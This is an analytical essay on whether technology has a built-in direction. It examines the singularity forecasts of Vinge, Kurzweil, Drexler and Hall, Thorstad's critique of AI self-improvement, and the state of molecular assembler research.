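# Does technological progress have a built-in direction? Determinism in forecasts of the singularity

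## What would it mean for technology to have a built-in direction?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist, and the historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that feudalism grew out of the stirrup and the heavy plough. *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004) observed that historians of technology have largely stopped arguing about claims that stark. Determinist talk is still common outside their field, especially in discussions of technologies that have barely begun to exist.

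Forecasts of the technological singularity are a good example. The singularity is a predicted point at which technical change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for anyone to foresee what follows. The writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in a 1993 essay. In his version, according to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, a superintelligent machine keeps upgrading itself, technology advances at a rate people cannot comprehend, and the human era ends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later became the idea's best-known advocate. The philosopher Petr Jedlička is warier, calling the singularity a "putative technological threshold" in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

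Two machines appear often in these forecasts. One is the molecular assembler, or nanoassembler, a proposed programmable machine that nobody has yet built. It would make objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly. The futurist Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology", modelled the assembler on the machinery of living cells, such as the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to string small molecules together into proteins. According to Mody, Drexler's assembler could turn raw materials into almost any object that physics allows.

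The other machine is an artificial intelligence that surpasses people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Superhuman AI surpasses the best people at most of those tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman only at chess. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones remarks that slow progress in molecular nanotechnology has not led enthusiasts to predict a later singularity, because they now expect AGI to solve everything.

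Drexler wrote of assemblers that "their emergence seems almost inevitable". Does that make him and others who expect a singularity determinists? Some of them object to the word. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, calls the charge a tired straw man when critics aim it at transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to transform the human body and mind). He cites a fellow transhumanist, David Wood, who grants that the determinist strain is vocal but denies that it is the only one. The dispute is hard to settle because "inevitable" can mean several things, and a person may believe some of them and not others.

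### What determinists claim

Mody takes his definition from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, who divided determinism into the idea that technology develops by an autonomous, internal logic and the idea that technology determines how a society organises itself. Bijker added that the two ideas reinforce each other. Anyone who thinks technology comes before society will easily see technical choices as purely technical. But a person can hold either idea alone. Someone might believe that the car remade cities and also that a quite different vehicle would have done so under other laws and fuel prices. Only the idea of an internal logic bears on whether technology has a direction of its own.

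The encyclopedia article *Social Construction of Technology* describes two ways this logic could work. Scientists could make discoveries that engineers then apply, or each invention could grow directly out of earlier ones. In both cases, society has no influence on what comes next.

In 1994, the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted the range of views called technological determinism into three senses. In the lawlike sense, the state of technology at one time and the laws of nature together allow only one course, whatever people want. In the normative sense, technology seems to run by itself because people base their decisions on standards such as efficiency and no longer judge machines by anything else. In the unintended consequences sense, technology looks out of control because it has effects that nobody planned.

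Aircraft illustrate all three senses. A lawlike determinist thinks that the aeroplane had to come. A normative determinist thinks that aircraft kept getting cheaper to run because airlines and engineers judged them by cost. An unintended consequence might be that influenza now crosses oceans in a day. If the normative account is right, people should be able to change the direction of aircraft design by changing the standard they judge it by. Unintended consequences don't give technology a direction. Only the lawlike account implies that technology would keep its course even if everyone changed their minds.

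Few people defend anything so strict. Jedlička separates a strong form, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society pushes back but technical momentum matters more. He cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has tried to make determinism more than a term of abuse. Dafoe argues that determinists and their opponents may each be right at a different scale of analysis. A historian who follows one design team for a year will see arguments, compromises and accidents, while one who compares centuries will see tools growing more powerful nearly everywhere. The economist Robert Heilbroner made the same allowance for his own determinism. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he suggested that scientific understanding developed in roughly parallel sequence in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West, provided one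 looks at broad outlines and ignores inner detail.

A view that broad supports only general predictions. "Technology becomes more capable" is probably a safe prediction over a thousand years, but it is also nearly uninformative. The prediction that research will produce a molecular assembler is about a specific machine, so it needs evidence beyond the broad pattern.

### Five claims about a goal

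Suppose that the goal in question is some particular machine or capability. At least five claims about it pass under the name of inevitability:

1. The goal is physically possible.
2. Someone will reach it.
3. Research will reach it whatever route it takes (a fixed endpoint).
4. Technologies must appear in roughly one order and one form on the way (a fixed path).
5. All research is heading for it.

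Powered flight shows that a technology can be possible without being certain to arrive. People knew from birds that a body heavier than air can propel itself through it long before the Wright brothers flew their aeroplane in 1903, but a world without light engines would have had the same birds and no aeroplanes. The arrival of aeroplanes does not show that the endpoint was fixed either. The Wrights used a petrol engine, a kind of engine that other people had developed for other purposes. If that had been the only way into the air, flight would have depended on a branch of engineering that might have developed differently.

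Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, and an airship with an engine flew half a century before the Wrights. This variety suggests that people would have achieved flight eventually, but not by a fixed route. Even if aircraft could only have been developed in one order, not all research in 1900 was directed at flight. Chemists were making dyes, and physicians were looking for antitoxins. Some work, most obviously on the petrol engine, turned out to help aviators even though it had other aims.

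The best starting evidence that a technology is possible is a working example in nature. Calculation can also provide evidence. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, recommends what Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and derivation from established physical laws to study machines that nobody can yet build. Bostrom concedes that this won't always give an uncontroversial yes or no. A physical law that forbids the machine would count against possibility, and so would a relevant difference between the machine and its natural model. A sparrow doesn't show that an airliner with three hundred passengers can fly. Similarly, a ribosome works with soft molecules in water, so it leaves doubts about a device meant to work in steel or silicon.

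The claim that someone will reach the goal needs more support: prototypes that already do part of the job, steady progress on the missing parts, and funders willing to keep paying. Evidence against it would include a bottleneck that persists despite efforts to remove it, or a decision by funders to stop. A bottleneck is a required capability whose absence holds back the whole, however far the other capabilities advance. Without a date or a condition, though, no failure can refute the claim, because its defender can always say that success will take longer.

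A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts if people hear it and believe it. Mody argues that advocates of a new technology talk as if its future were settled, and by doing so recruit the people and institutions that make such a future plausible. Jedlička compares this to sociology's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens by quoting the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who hold that technology may not drive history, but that the belief of influential people that it does has real consequences. If investors fund a machine because they think it inevitable, and it then arrives, its arrival supports the forecast but is much weaker evidence that technology has an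 internal logic, because the investors' belief helped produce the machine.

The claim that technology has a fixed endpoint is harder to test because it concerns routes that nobody took. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", the most careful statement of the idea, is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, so long as research and development do not effectively stop. On this view, funding can bring one capability forward and delay another, but the delayed one still arrives eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or people might never develop the one technology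 that would provide it, even though they could have done so and research elsewhere continued.

The conjecture is weaker than it sounds because it concerns capabilities, not particular machines. "Crossing an ocean in a day" is a capability that an airship, an aeroplane or a rocket might provide. A forecaster who predicts a particular machine has to show that nothing else would do the same job. Bostrom also points out that people who obtain a capability need not use it. He allows that someone who accepts his broad view of technology may still think that, if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution would come at another time and place, or that a slow trickle of invention would replace it.

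The obvious evidence for a fixed endpoint is convergence, where separate lines of research or separate societies arrive at the same result. Convergence is strong evidence if they worked independently, but very weak evidence if, for example, two laboratories had read the same papers. Evidence against a fixed endpoint would include separate lines of research settling on different results, or one society finding a capability that others never found despite long effort.

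Heilbroner defended the idea that technology follows a fixed path. He believed that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage in a conquest of nature that has "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and that no society can reach hydroelectric power before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before it has lived with electricity. He offered three kinds of evidence. First, different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Second, technology rarely skips stages, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Third, scientists seem able to predict in general terms what technology will do decades ahead. He attributed these patterns to two constraints, the knowledge an age has accumulated and its skill with materials. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine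 needs large, fairly accurate iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting piston to cylinder.

Heilbroner did not call any of this proof. The constraints do seem real, and they explain why some things must come before others. They don't show that only one thing could come next. Gilfillan's list cuts both ways here: Heilbroner read such clusters of inventions as a sign that technology follows a sequence, but 21 means of flying are also 21 forms, where a strictly fixed path would have one. He also limited his sequence to societies that want to develop a technology of production, and he accepted that rewards and policy steer where technology advances. So a path could be fixed and still lead nowhere, if people stopped walking it. (The five claims are in order of ambition, then, and do not form a strict chain in which each contains all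 those before it.)

A society that skipped a stage would be evidence against a fixed path, as would engineers choosing between workable alternatives for reasons outside engineering. Scholars of the social construction of technology, who study how social groups shape machines, have looked for such choices. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* reports their general finding that social choices influence innovation at every point.

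Anyone claiming that all research is heading for one goal would need to look at what researchers said they wanted, what their funders paid for and what they counted as success. A single large body of work with another aim is enough to refute the claim. Convergence between fields can be mistaken for a shared goal. The physicist Heinrich Rohrer, a co-inventor of the scanning tunnelling microscope, drew a chart with one line for the shrinking parts that engineers could make and another for the growing molecules that chemists could make. The lines meet at the nanometre scale, which shows that the two kinds of work had come to deal with things of the same size, but not that either was on its way to an assembler. Mody describes nanotechnology as a "community of communities", in which surface scientists, molecular biologists, electrical engineers and many others keep their own expertise.

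### Speed, endpoint and purpose

Arguments about the singularity often conflate three questions: how fast technology changes, where it will end up, and whether its development has a purpose. The speed of change does not determine where it leads, and technology could reach a particular end state without that being its purpose.

The speed of technological progress is easier to measure than its direction. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, describes a rate. It doesn't describe what people will do with the chips. Faster doubling would bring technology to its destination sooner if it had one, but that would need separate evidence.

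An endpoint can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location cannot be predicted one hour after she sets out, but who will certainly be at her destination after five hours. The comparison is fair as a point about prediction, but the traveller arrives because she intends to, whereas technology is developed by many people with different aims. A forecaster who is equally certain where technology will end up needs some other reason to expect that outcome, such as a physical constraint, a lasting demand or competition between rivals.

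Teleology is explaining a process by a goal it is said to move towards. This can be a good explanation of a single project. The Wrights, for example, built a wind tunnel because they wanted to fly. It goes wrong when the goal is used to explain the work of people who never had it. Mody quotes two writers on nanotechnology who call medieval glass workers the first nanotechnologists because tiny particles of gold coloured their windows, but the glass workers were trying to make coloured windows.

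Technology may still have a direction in a weaker sense. Bostrom argues that useful knowledge accumulates, so each generation has tended to start from a more advanced position than the last, though some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods. He also finds a direction in the physical universe's steady increase in entropy (roughly, disorder), which involves no purpose. He avoids calling the growth of technical capability "progress" because the word implies that things are getting better, and a society can gain new powers without things getting better.

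## Why do singularity forecasters expect technology to reach one goal?

Anyone who forecasts a singularity has to explain how research that nobody steers could lead to one particular machine. Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Eric Drexler and J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, each offered an explanation. None claims to know the route in detail. Vinge relies mainly on competition, Kurzweil on compounding growth, Drexler on physical law and steps that pay for themselves, and Hall on the variety of research.

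### Many routes and a race

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding" (reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*). He was surer of the outcome than of how it would happen. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him as writing that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

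Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave a fuller argument, which has four premises:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will keep improving.
2. Several kinds of work could create an intelligence greater than a person's: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.
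3. A greater intelligence would speed up technical progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences.
4. Every advance in automation gives its owners such an advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world were afraid of it.

He took the "if" seriously. At a 1992 workshop, he reported, most participants expected computer hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than the usual estimates allow, which might leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would have very powerful machines,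 but nothing would wake up. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

Vinge leaves open whether the goal is possible. If it is, his argument would show that someone will reach it and that closing one route would only send people down another, so the endpoint would be fixed without a fixed path. He comes close to saying that some research is already heading there, because he thought that people who built networks and interfaces were amplifying human intelligence, mostly without recognising it. But people can contribute to a goal without pursuing it, and Vinge gives no reason to think that all research contributes to this one.

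Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, which is reasonable if the routes don't share an obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four routes has a 30% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. However, Vinge says the first three depend largely on better hardware. Suppose hardware has a 50% chance of improving enough and, if it does, each of those three has a 60% chance of success. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the probability that at least one of the four succeeds falls to about 63%.

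Competition explains why people keep automating, but not why automation would end at superhuman intelligence. A firm can beat its rivals with cheap machines that each do one job well.

The premise about greater intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people can. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large each improvement would be, or whether the next one would be harder to make.

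### One curve after another

Kurzweil's central idea, the law of accelerating returns, concerns the pace of technology as a whole. He described its mechanism in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they design them on computers that work out many of the details. Better tools make it easier to build still better tools, so innovation is "multiplicative, not additive".

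Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. According to Fisher and Severini, he expects each one to follow an S-curve, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off. But new technologies build on old ones, and each S-curve is steeper than the last, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He also has to assume that nothing essential runs out. An online outline of his premises, *The law of accelerating returns*, describes the resources for growth as "relatively unbounded". From this he concludes that progress will keep accelerating and that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence within a few decades.

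Kurzweil (2001) predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. In *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, which is enough to produce this figure. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress. If the rate instead rises continuously, the total is closer to 15,000.

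Kurzweil also extends the curve far beyond technology. According to Fisher and Severini, he starts it with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and continues it through life, brains capable of abstract thought and human technology to the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. He expects intelligence to then spread from Earth and reorganise the matter and energy of the universe for computation. He calls the spread of order the "purpose" of technological change and the singularity our "destiny".

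This is teleology, and it brings Kurzweil closer than the other forecasters to claiming that all research is heading for one goal. The curve is poor evidence for that claim because Kurzweil chose its milestones by looking back from the present. Any list of the steps that led to human technology will appear to be heading for human technology, just as a list of the steps that led to orchids would appear to be heading for orchids.

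### What a growth curve leaves out

Even if a quantity keeps growing exponentially, its growth rate alone doesn't show that technology will reach a particular goal. A forecaster also has to know how much of that quantity the goal requires.

Vinge and Kurzweil try to support their forecasts by comparing computers with brains, but the predicted date depends heavily on the comparison. Some participants at Vinge's workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others feared the gap was a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every two years, closing the first gap takes about 20 years and closing the second takes about 66. Someone would still have to write the software, which Vinge expected to involve many false starts.

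Growth may also level off. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles about every two years while it is small, but has a ceiling of 1,000. On the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. If pure exponential growth would have brought the quantity to E, its actual size is 1,000E ÷ (999 + E).

| Years | Pure exponential growth | Growth with a ceiling of 1,000 |
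|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.6 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 13.3 | 100 | 91 |
| 19.9 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 26.6 | 10,000 | 909 |

When the exponential has grown tenfold, the two curves differ by less than 1%, too little to detect in most real data. When it has grown a thousandfold, the curve with a ceiling is only half as high as the exponential. If the ceiling were a million instead of a thousand, the difference at tenfold growth would be smaller still. Early data therefore provide very little evidence about where a ceiling is, or whether there is one.

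The physicist Theodore Modis, who forecasts with S-curves, has made this kind of objection to Kurzweil. Citing Modis, Thorstad (2024) warns in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who extrapolate accelerating growth tend to neglect the chance that it will flatten out. Thorstad's example is the world's population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. It is a little over eight billion in 2026, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

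Kurzweil answers that one curve may flatten, but another technology will take over. Modis forecast that internet use would level off much sooner than it did, which is a reason to be careful about predicting ceilings. As the table illustrates, early figures fit a low ceiling, a high ceiling and no ceiling almost equally well, so Modis can misread them as easily as Kurzweil can.

Even an endless series of new technologies would not guarantee exponential growth. Suppose the first technology improves performance a thousandfold. If every successor arrives on time and does the same, growth is exponential on average. But if each successor's gain is only the square root of the one before, the gains are 1,000, about 32, about 5.6 and so on, and the combined improvement never exceeds a millionfold. Kurzweil's forecast depends on successors continuing to arrive promptly and bring gains as large as before.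 The history of computing shows that this can happen for decades, but not that it always will.

### Borrowing a curve from another field

Growth in one field is weak evidence about growth in another. Fisher and Severini describe an early forecast that relied on such evidence. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams inferred a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal extraction, and he later extended the law to thought. He expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

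In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accuses modern forecasters of doing the same with Moore's law. He points out that the law predicted the development of chips so well partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to keep up with it. Other fields have no such road map, and they have limits of their own. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. They overlooked the intense concentration users needed to send each bit, and how little anyone knew about the way particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

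Another of Nordmann's examples is the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from a single drop of blood. Some people expected it to transform diagnosis, but doctors already had more physiological data than they could use. They lacked the knowledge of disease that would make more data helpful, and faster chips alone do not provide that knowledge.

Nordmann was right about 2020, though he may have been too dismissive of brain-computer interfaces. With implanted electrodes and better decoding software, some paralysed people have since communicated at more than 60 words a minute. This progress came partly from changing the method, as Kurzweil would expect.

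The best reply to Nordmann is in the readers' comments under his article. One reader notes that believers in the singularity accept that some technologies improve slowly. Another argues that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that the forecast depends on whether people can get enough processing power to create an AI that improves itself. Defending the forecast about AI this way means giving up most of Kurzweil's general law. Anyone who forecasts a molecular assembler would then need separate evidence for it or have to assume that the AI will invent one.

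### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the further claim that self-improving AI will then quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A temporary period of fast growth would not be enough. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and many forecasters expect it much sooner. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level less than a year later, and becomes infinite a year and a half from the start.

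In Bostrom's formula, which Thorstad discusses, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose the AI does the research itself, so effort is proportional to its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

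Thorstad expects new ideas to become harder to find, because researchers usually find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Moore's law continued only because the industry added enough money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014.

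Bottlenecks could slow growth too. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole will run at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Transistors are already close to their physical limits. Thorstad puts the best ones at only about ten times the diameter of an atom.

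A defender can reply that the chip industry is encouraging because extra effort overcame rising difficulty for more than forty years. If AI can do research, more capable AI will supply more effort. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, but he argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. The dispute is therefore about whether effort or difficulty grows faster, and examples from drugs and farming can't settle that for AI.

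The philosopher David Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compares an average person with Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

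One of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in measures such as chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, both sides can choose units that make growth look the way they expect.

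### Steps that pay for themselves

In *Engines Of Creation*, Drexler bases his case for the molecular assembler on feasibility and competition rather than a growth curve. He notes that cells already contain working molecular machines and that people can combine such parts into more complex machines. The path to assemblers has many steps, but he argues that "each step will bring the next in reach" and bring immediate rewards, and that firms and countries will keep competing for those rewards. He concludes that assemblers are almost inevitable unless worldwide destruction or worldwide controls stop the race.

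His main example of a path starts with biochemists who design new proteins because industry wants better enzymes. Some of those proteins could then lay down carbon atoms to make diamond fibre, which aerospace companies would buy by the ton. More elaborate protein machines could build tougher machines that survive heat and dryness. Some of these would be assemblers, though most of the people involved would not need to want one.

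If every premise held, Drexler would have shown that assemblers are possible and that someone will build them. He rejects a fixed path because he thinks other routes exist, and he doesn't claim that all research is heading for assemblers.

However, the chain fails if any step fails. If ten steps must all succeed and each has a 90% chance, the chain has about a 35% chance. Drexler's own account of evolution shows what can happen when a step brings no benefit. In billions of years, life has never replaced its protein machinery with anything tougher. Drexler explains that this is because evolution works through small changes, and a cell can't shut down while it replaces its old system. Engineers have more freedom because they can plan ahead and persuade a funder to pay for a step that earns nothing. But then progress depends on the funder's decision, and the rewards along the way no longer guarantee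 it.

Drexler's argument for a fixed endpoint is more general. He compares technology to a race towards the limits of natural law, in which "the finish line is predictable" although nobody can foresee the runners' route or speed. Physical law does limit what is possible, but that doesn't mean people will reach those limits in every direction. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but airlines went back to slower aircraft because they cost less to run.

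Two of Drexler's own examples count against the idea of a single goal. One is an experiment by the biochemist Sol Spiegelman, in which strands of RNA competed to make copies of themselves in a test tube. Whatever sequence the experimenter started with, the same kind of molecule won, about 220 units long. But when the test tube also contained an enzyme that cuts RNA, the winners were molecules that copied themselves more slowly and folded in a way that protected them. Competition leads to a predictable result only while the conditions for success stay the same, and for a technology those conditions include prices, laws and what people want.

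In the other example, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny machines could carry out chemical synthesis. Drexler notes that biochemists later learned to make DNA to order using chemical shortcuts instead of such machines. If chemists and biologists keep finding such shortcuts, they could take over the assembler's most valuable jobs one at a time, and people would have less and less reason to build an assembler.

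### Trying everything

Hall's argument is the most surprising, because he starts from evidence that research has strayed from its original goals. Writing for the Foresight Institute around 2009, he said that nanotechnology and AI both began with a powerful vision. Funding then attracted people who cared more about money than the vision, and most research turned to near-term applications that did little to advance it. "However, evolution works," he wrote, so both fields would eventually break through "by trying everything". Nobody can yet tell which sidetracks will turn out to be necessary.

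Hall thus no longer claims that all research is heading for the goal, but still claims that research will reach it. This position is coherent, but it depends on the goal being within reach and the search lasting long enough. Suppose that each attempt has one chance in a thousand of success. After 1,000 attempts the probability of at least one success is 63%, and after 3,000 it is 95%. The probability keeps rising towards certainty as long as people keep trying and the odds per attempt don't get worse.

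If interest fades, the result is quite different. Suppose a field has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in its first decade, and the chance halves every decade afterwards as people and money leave. The field then has only about a 19% chance of ever succeeding, even if a few enthusiasts carry on forever.

Researchers can't try every possibility. A protein 100 units long, with 20 possible units at each position, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Researchers have to choose what to try, and according to Hall, they mostly choose what will pay in the near term. They will find the assembler this way only if profitable work leads towards it, which is Drexler's premise about steps and rewards. Evolution, which Hall uses as a model, has produced the ribosome but not the assembler in billions of years.

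Hall's "futurist's intuition" was that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that, which implies roughly 2019 and 2029. The AI of 2019 did not match people at most intellectual tasks, which counts against his timing. But almost no delay could disprove his claim that both fields will "eventually" succeed.

### Forecasts that allow for failure

A forecaster who gives a probability can accept much of this criticism without abandoning the forecast. Fisher and Severini call Vinge and Kurzweil "strong transformationalists" because the two treat a radical transformation as inevitable. Bostrom is a weak transformationalist. He thinks people will probably create superintelligence if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, but he doesn't claim that either condition is guaranteed. He can lower his estimate if a trend flattens, whereas the same evidence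 would count against Kurzweil's law.

Modest forecasts also require less growth. AI could surpass people at most intellectual tasks and then level off, which would fulfil a forecast of superhuman AI without runaway growth. Modis's S-curves and most of Thorstad's objections don't rule this out.

A forecast stated as a probability still needs evidence. Bostrom argues that AI would very likely go from roughly human level to superintelligence within minutes, days, months or at most years, but Thorstad finds his reasons too weak to support this. One reason is that software copies of human brains, if anyone made them, would be easy to improve at first. Thorstad agrees, but Bostrom himself concedes that such improvements may soon bring diminishing returns. Fisher and Severini suspect that forecasters who avoid the word "destiny" may still assume that history has a direction, and they offer Bostrom's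 book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example. This can be checked by asking what would lower a forecaster's estimate. Given his two conditions, Bostrom would have to lower his if progress stalled for a long time or if someone found a physical obstacle to superintelligence.

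## Has nanotechnology research moved towards the molecular assembler?

Most nanotechnology research has had aims other than building a molecular assembler. Some of it has produced tools and parts that an assembler might use, but nobody has built one, and very few researchers have tried. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted "full molecular nanotechnology" for around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI, as Jones recalls on Soft Machines. In 2025, Jones judged that Drexler's vision was still largely unrealised.

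Kurzweil was partly right about the trend behind his forecast. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) estimated that the smallest features of technology were shrinking about fourfold per decade in each dimension. He expected most electronics and many mechanical devices to have parts less than 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) across by the 2020s. Chips already had parts that small when he wrote, and the parts have kept shrinking. But chip factories make them by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, billions of parts at a time. Nobody can reprogram such a factory to make other kinds of objects, such as chairs, so parts have become small without the arrival of a machine that can build anything from them.

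### How the assembler would work

Drexler has described two kinds of machine. The assemblers of *Engines of Creation* were tiny programmable robots that could copy themselves. In a later book, *Nanosystems* (1992), he moved the work into a nanofactory, a box that might fit on a desk, with its machinery fixed in place like the machinery of a car plant. It would make an object in roughly four steps:

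1. Selective pumps in the walls let in the right small molecules and keep out everything else, since a stray molecule of water or oxygen could damage the machinery.
2. Each molecule attaches to a conveyor, which carries it to a tool.
3. The tool presses the molecule against a chosen spot on the object under construction. A chemical bond forms there, and the tool pulls away, leaving the new atoms behind.
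4. Larger devices join the finished pieces into bigger ones until the object is complete.

The third step is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine makes chemical bonds by controlling which molecules meet and where. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and chemists choose ingredients and conditions that favour the product they want. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* by Baum (2003) describes one of Drexler's designs. A tool pushes a small carbon fragment into a molecule, twists a quarter turn to break half of the double bond that holds the fragment to the tool, and then pulls to break the other half.

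Kurzweil describes a computer that would broadcast each instruction to trillions of robot arms at once, so no arm would need to store the whole program. Switching off the broadcast would also stop the machines from copying themselves.

The performance targets in *Nanosystems* are very high. According to GiveWell's 2015 review *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and perform more than a million operations a second, and the whole system would make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that adds one atom per operation, a million times a second, would add 10¹⁰ atoms in that time, so the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working in parallel.

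Nobody could build that many by hand, so nanofactories would have to build other nanofactories. In a rough calculation for GiveWell, Drexler found that a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, with molecules one nanometre apart, would deliver 100 million molecules a second. He cut this to one million to be cautious, and still estimated that a nanofactory could make the parts for another one, about a metre across, in 1,000 seconds.

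These are targets for a machine that nobody has fully designed. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004), who both worked on assemblers, noted that *Nanosystems* offers several solutions to every basic problem but never picks one. They found this reassuring because they thought at least one solution to each problem was almost certain to work. That may be true of each problem separately, but an assembler needs solutions that work together. For example, a good motor is useless if its heat ruins the bearings next to it.

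### What people have done with single atoms

In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled out "IBM", their employer's name, with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that electrons jump the gap, and they kept the surface within a few degrees of absolute zero. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and the atoms slid across the metal without forming strong chemical bonds. The experiment showed that individual atoms could be positioned precisely, but not yet that they could be bonded into molecules this way.

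Researchers in Osaka came closer to Drexler's basic operation in 2003. They used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and a surface, to pull a chosen atom out of a cold silicon surface and put a silicon atom into a gap, using mechanical force alone. In 2008 an international group swapped silicon and tin atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si" in about an hour and a half. One device in Drexler's nanofactory would perform more than five billion operations in that time.

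Drexler's designs call for very stiff materials such as diamond, and much less has been achieved with diamond. A tool has to bond to the atoms it carries, then break that bond without pulling them back off the surface. A team that included Freitas and Merkle simulated tools for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. A tip that held the pair with germanium atoms failed to leave it behind in four runs out of five, and a tip that used silicon atoms failed every time. The researchers later reported that the germanium tool worked reliably in a better simulation, but they had tested the tools only in simulations.

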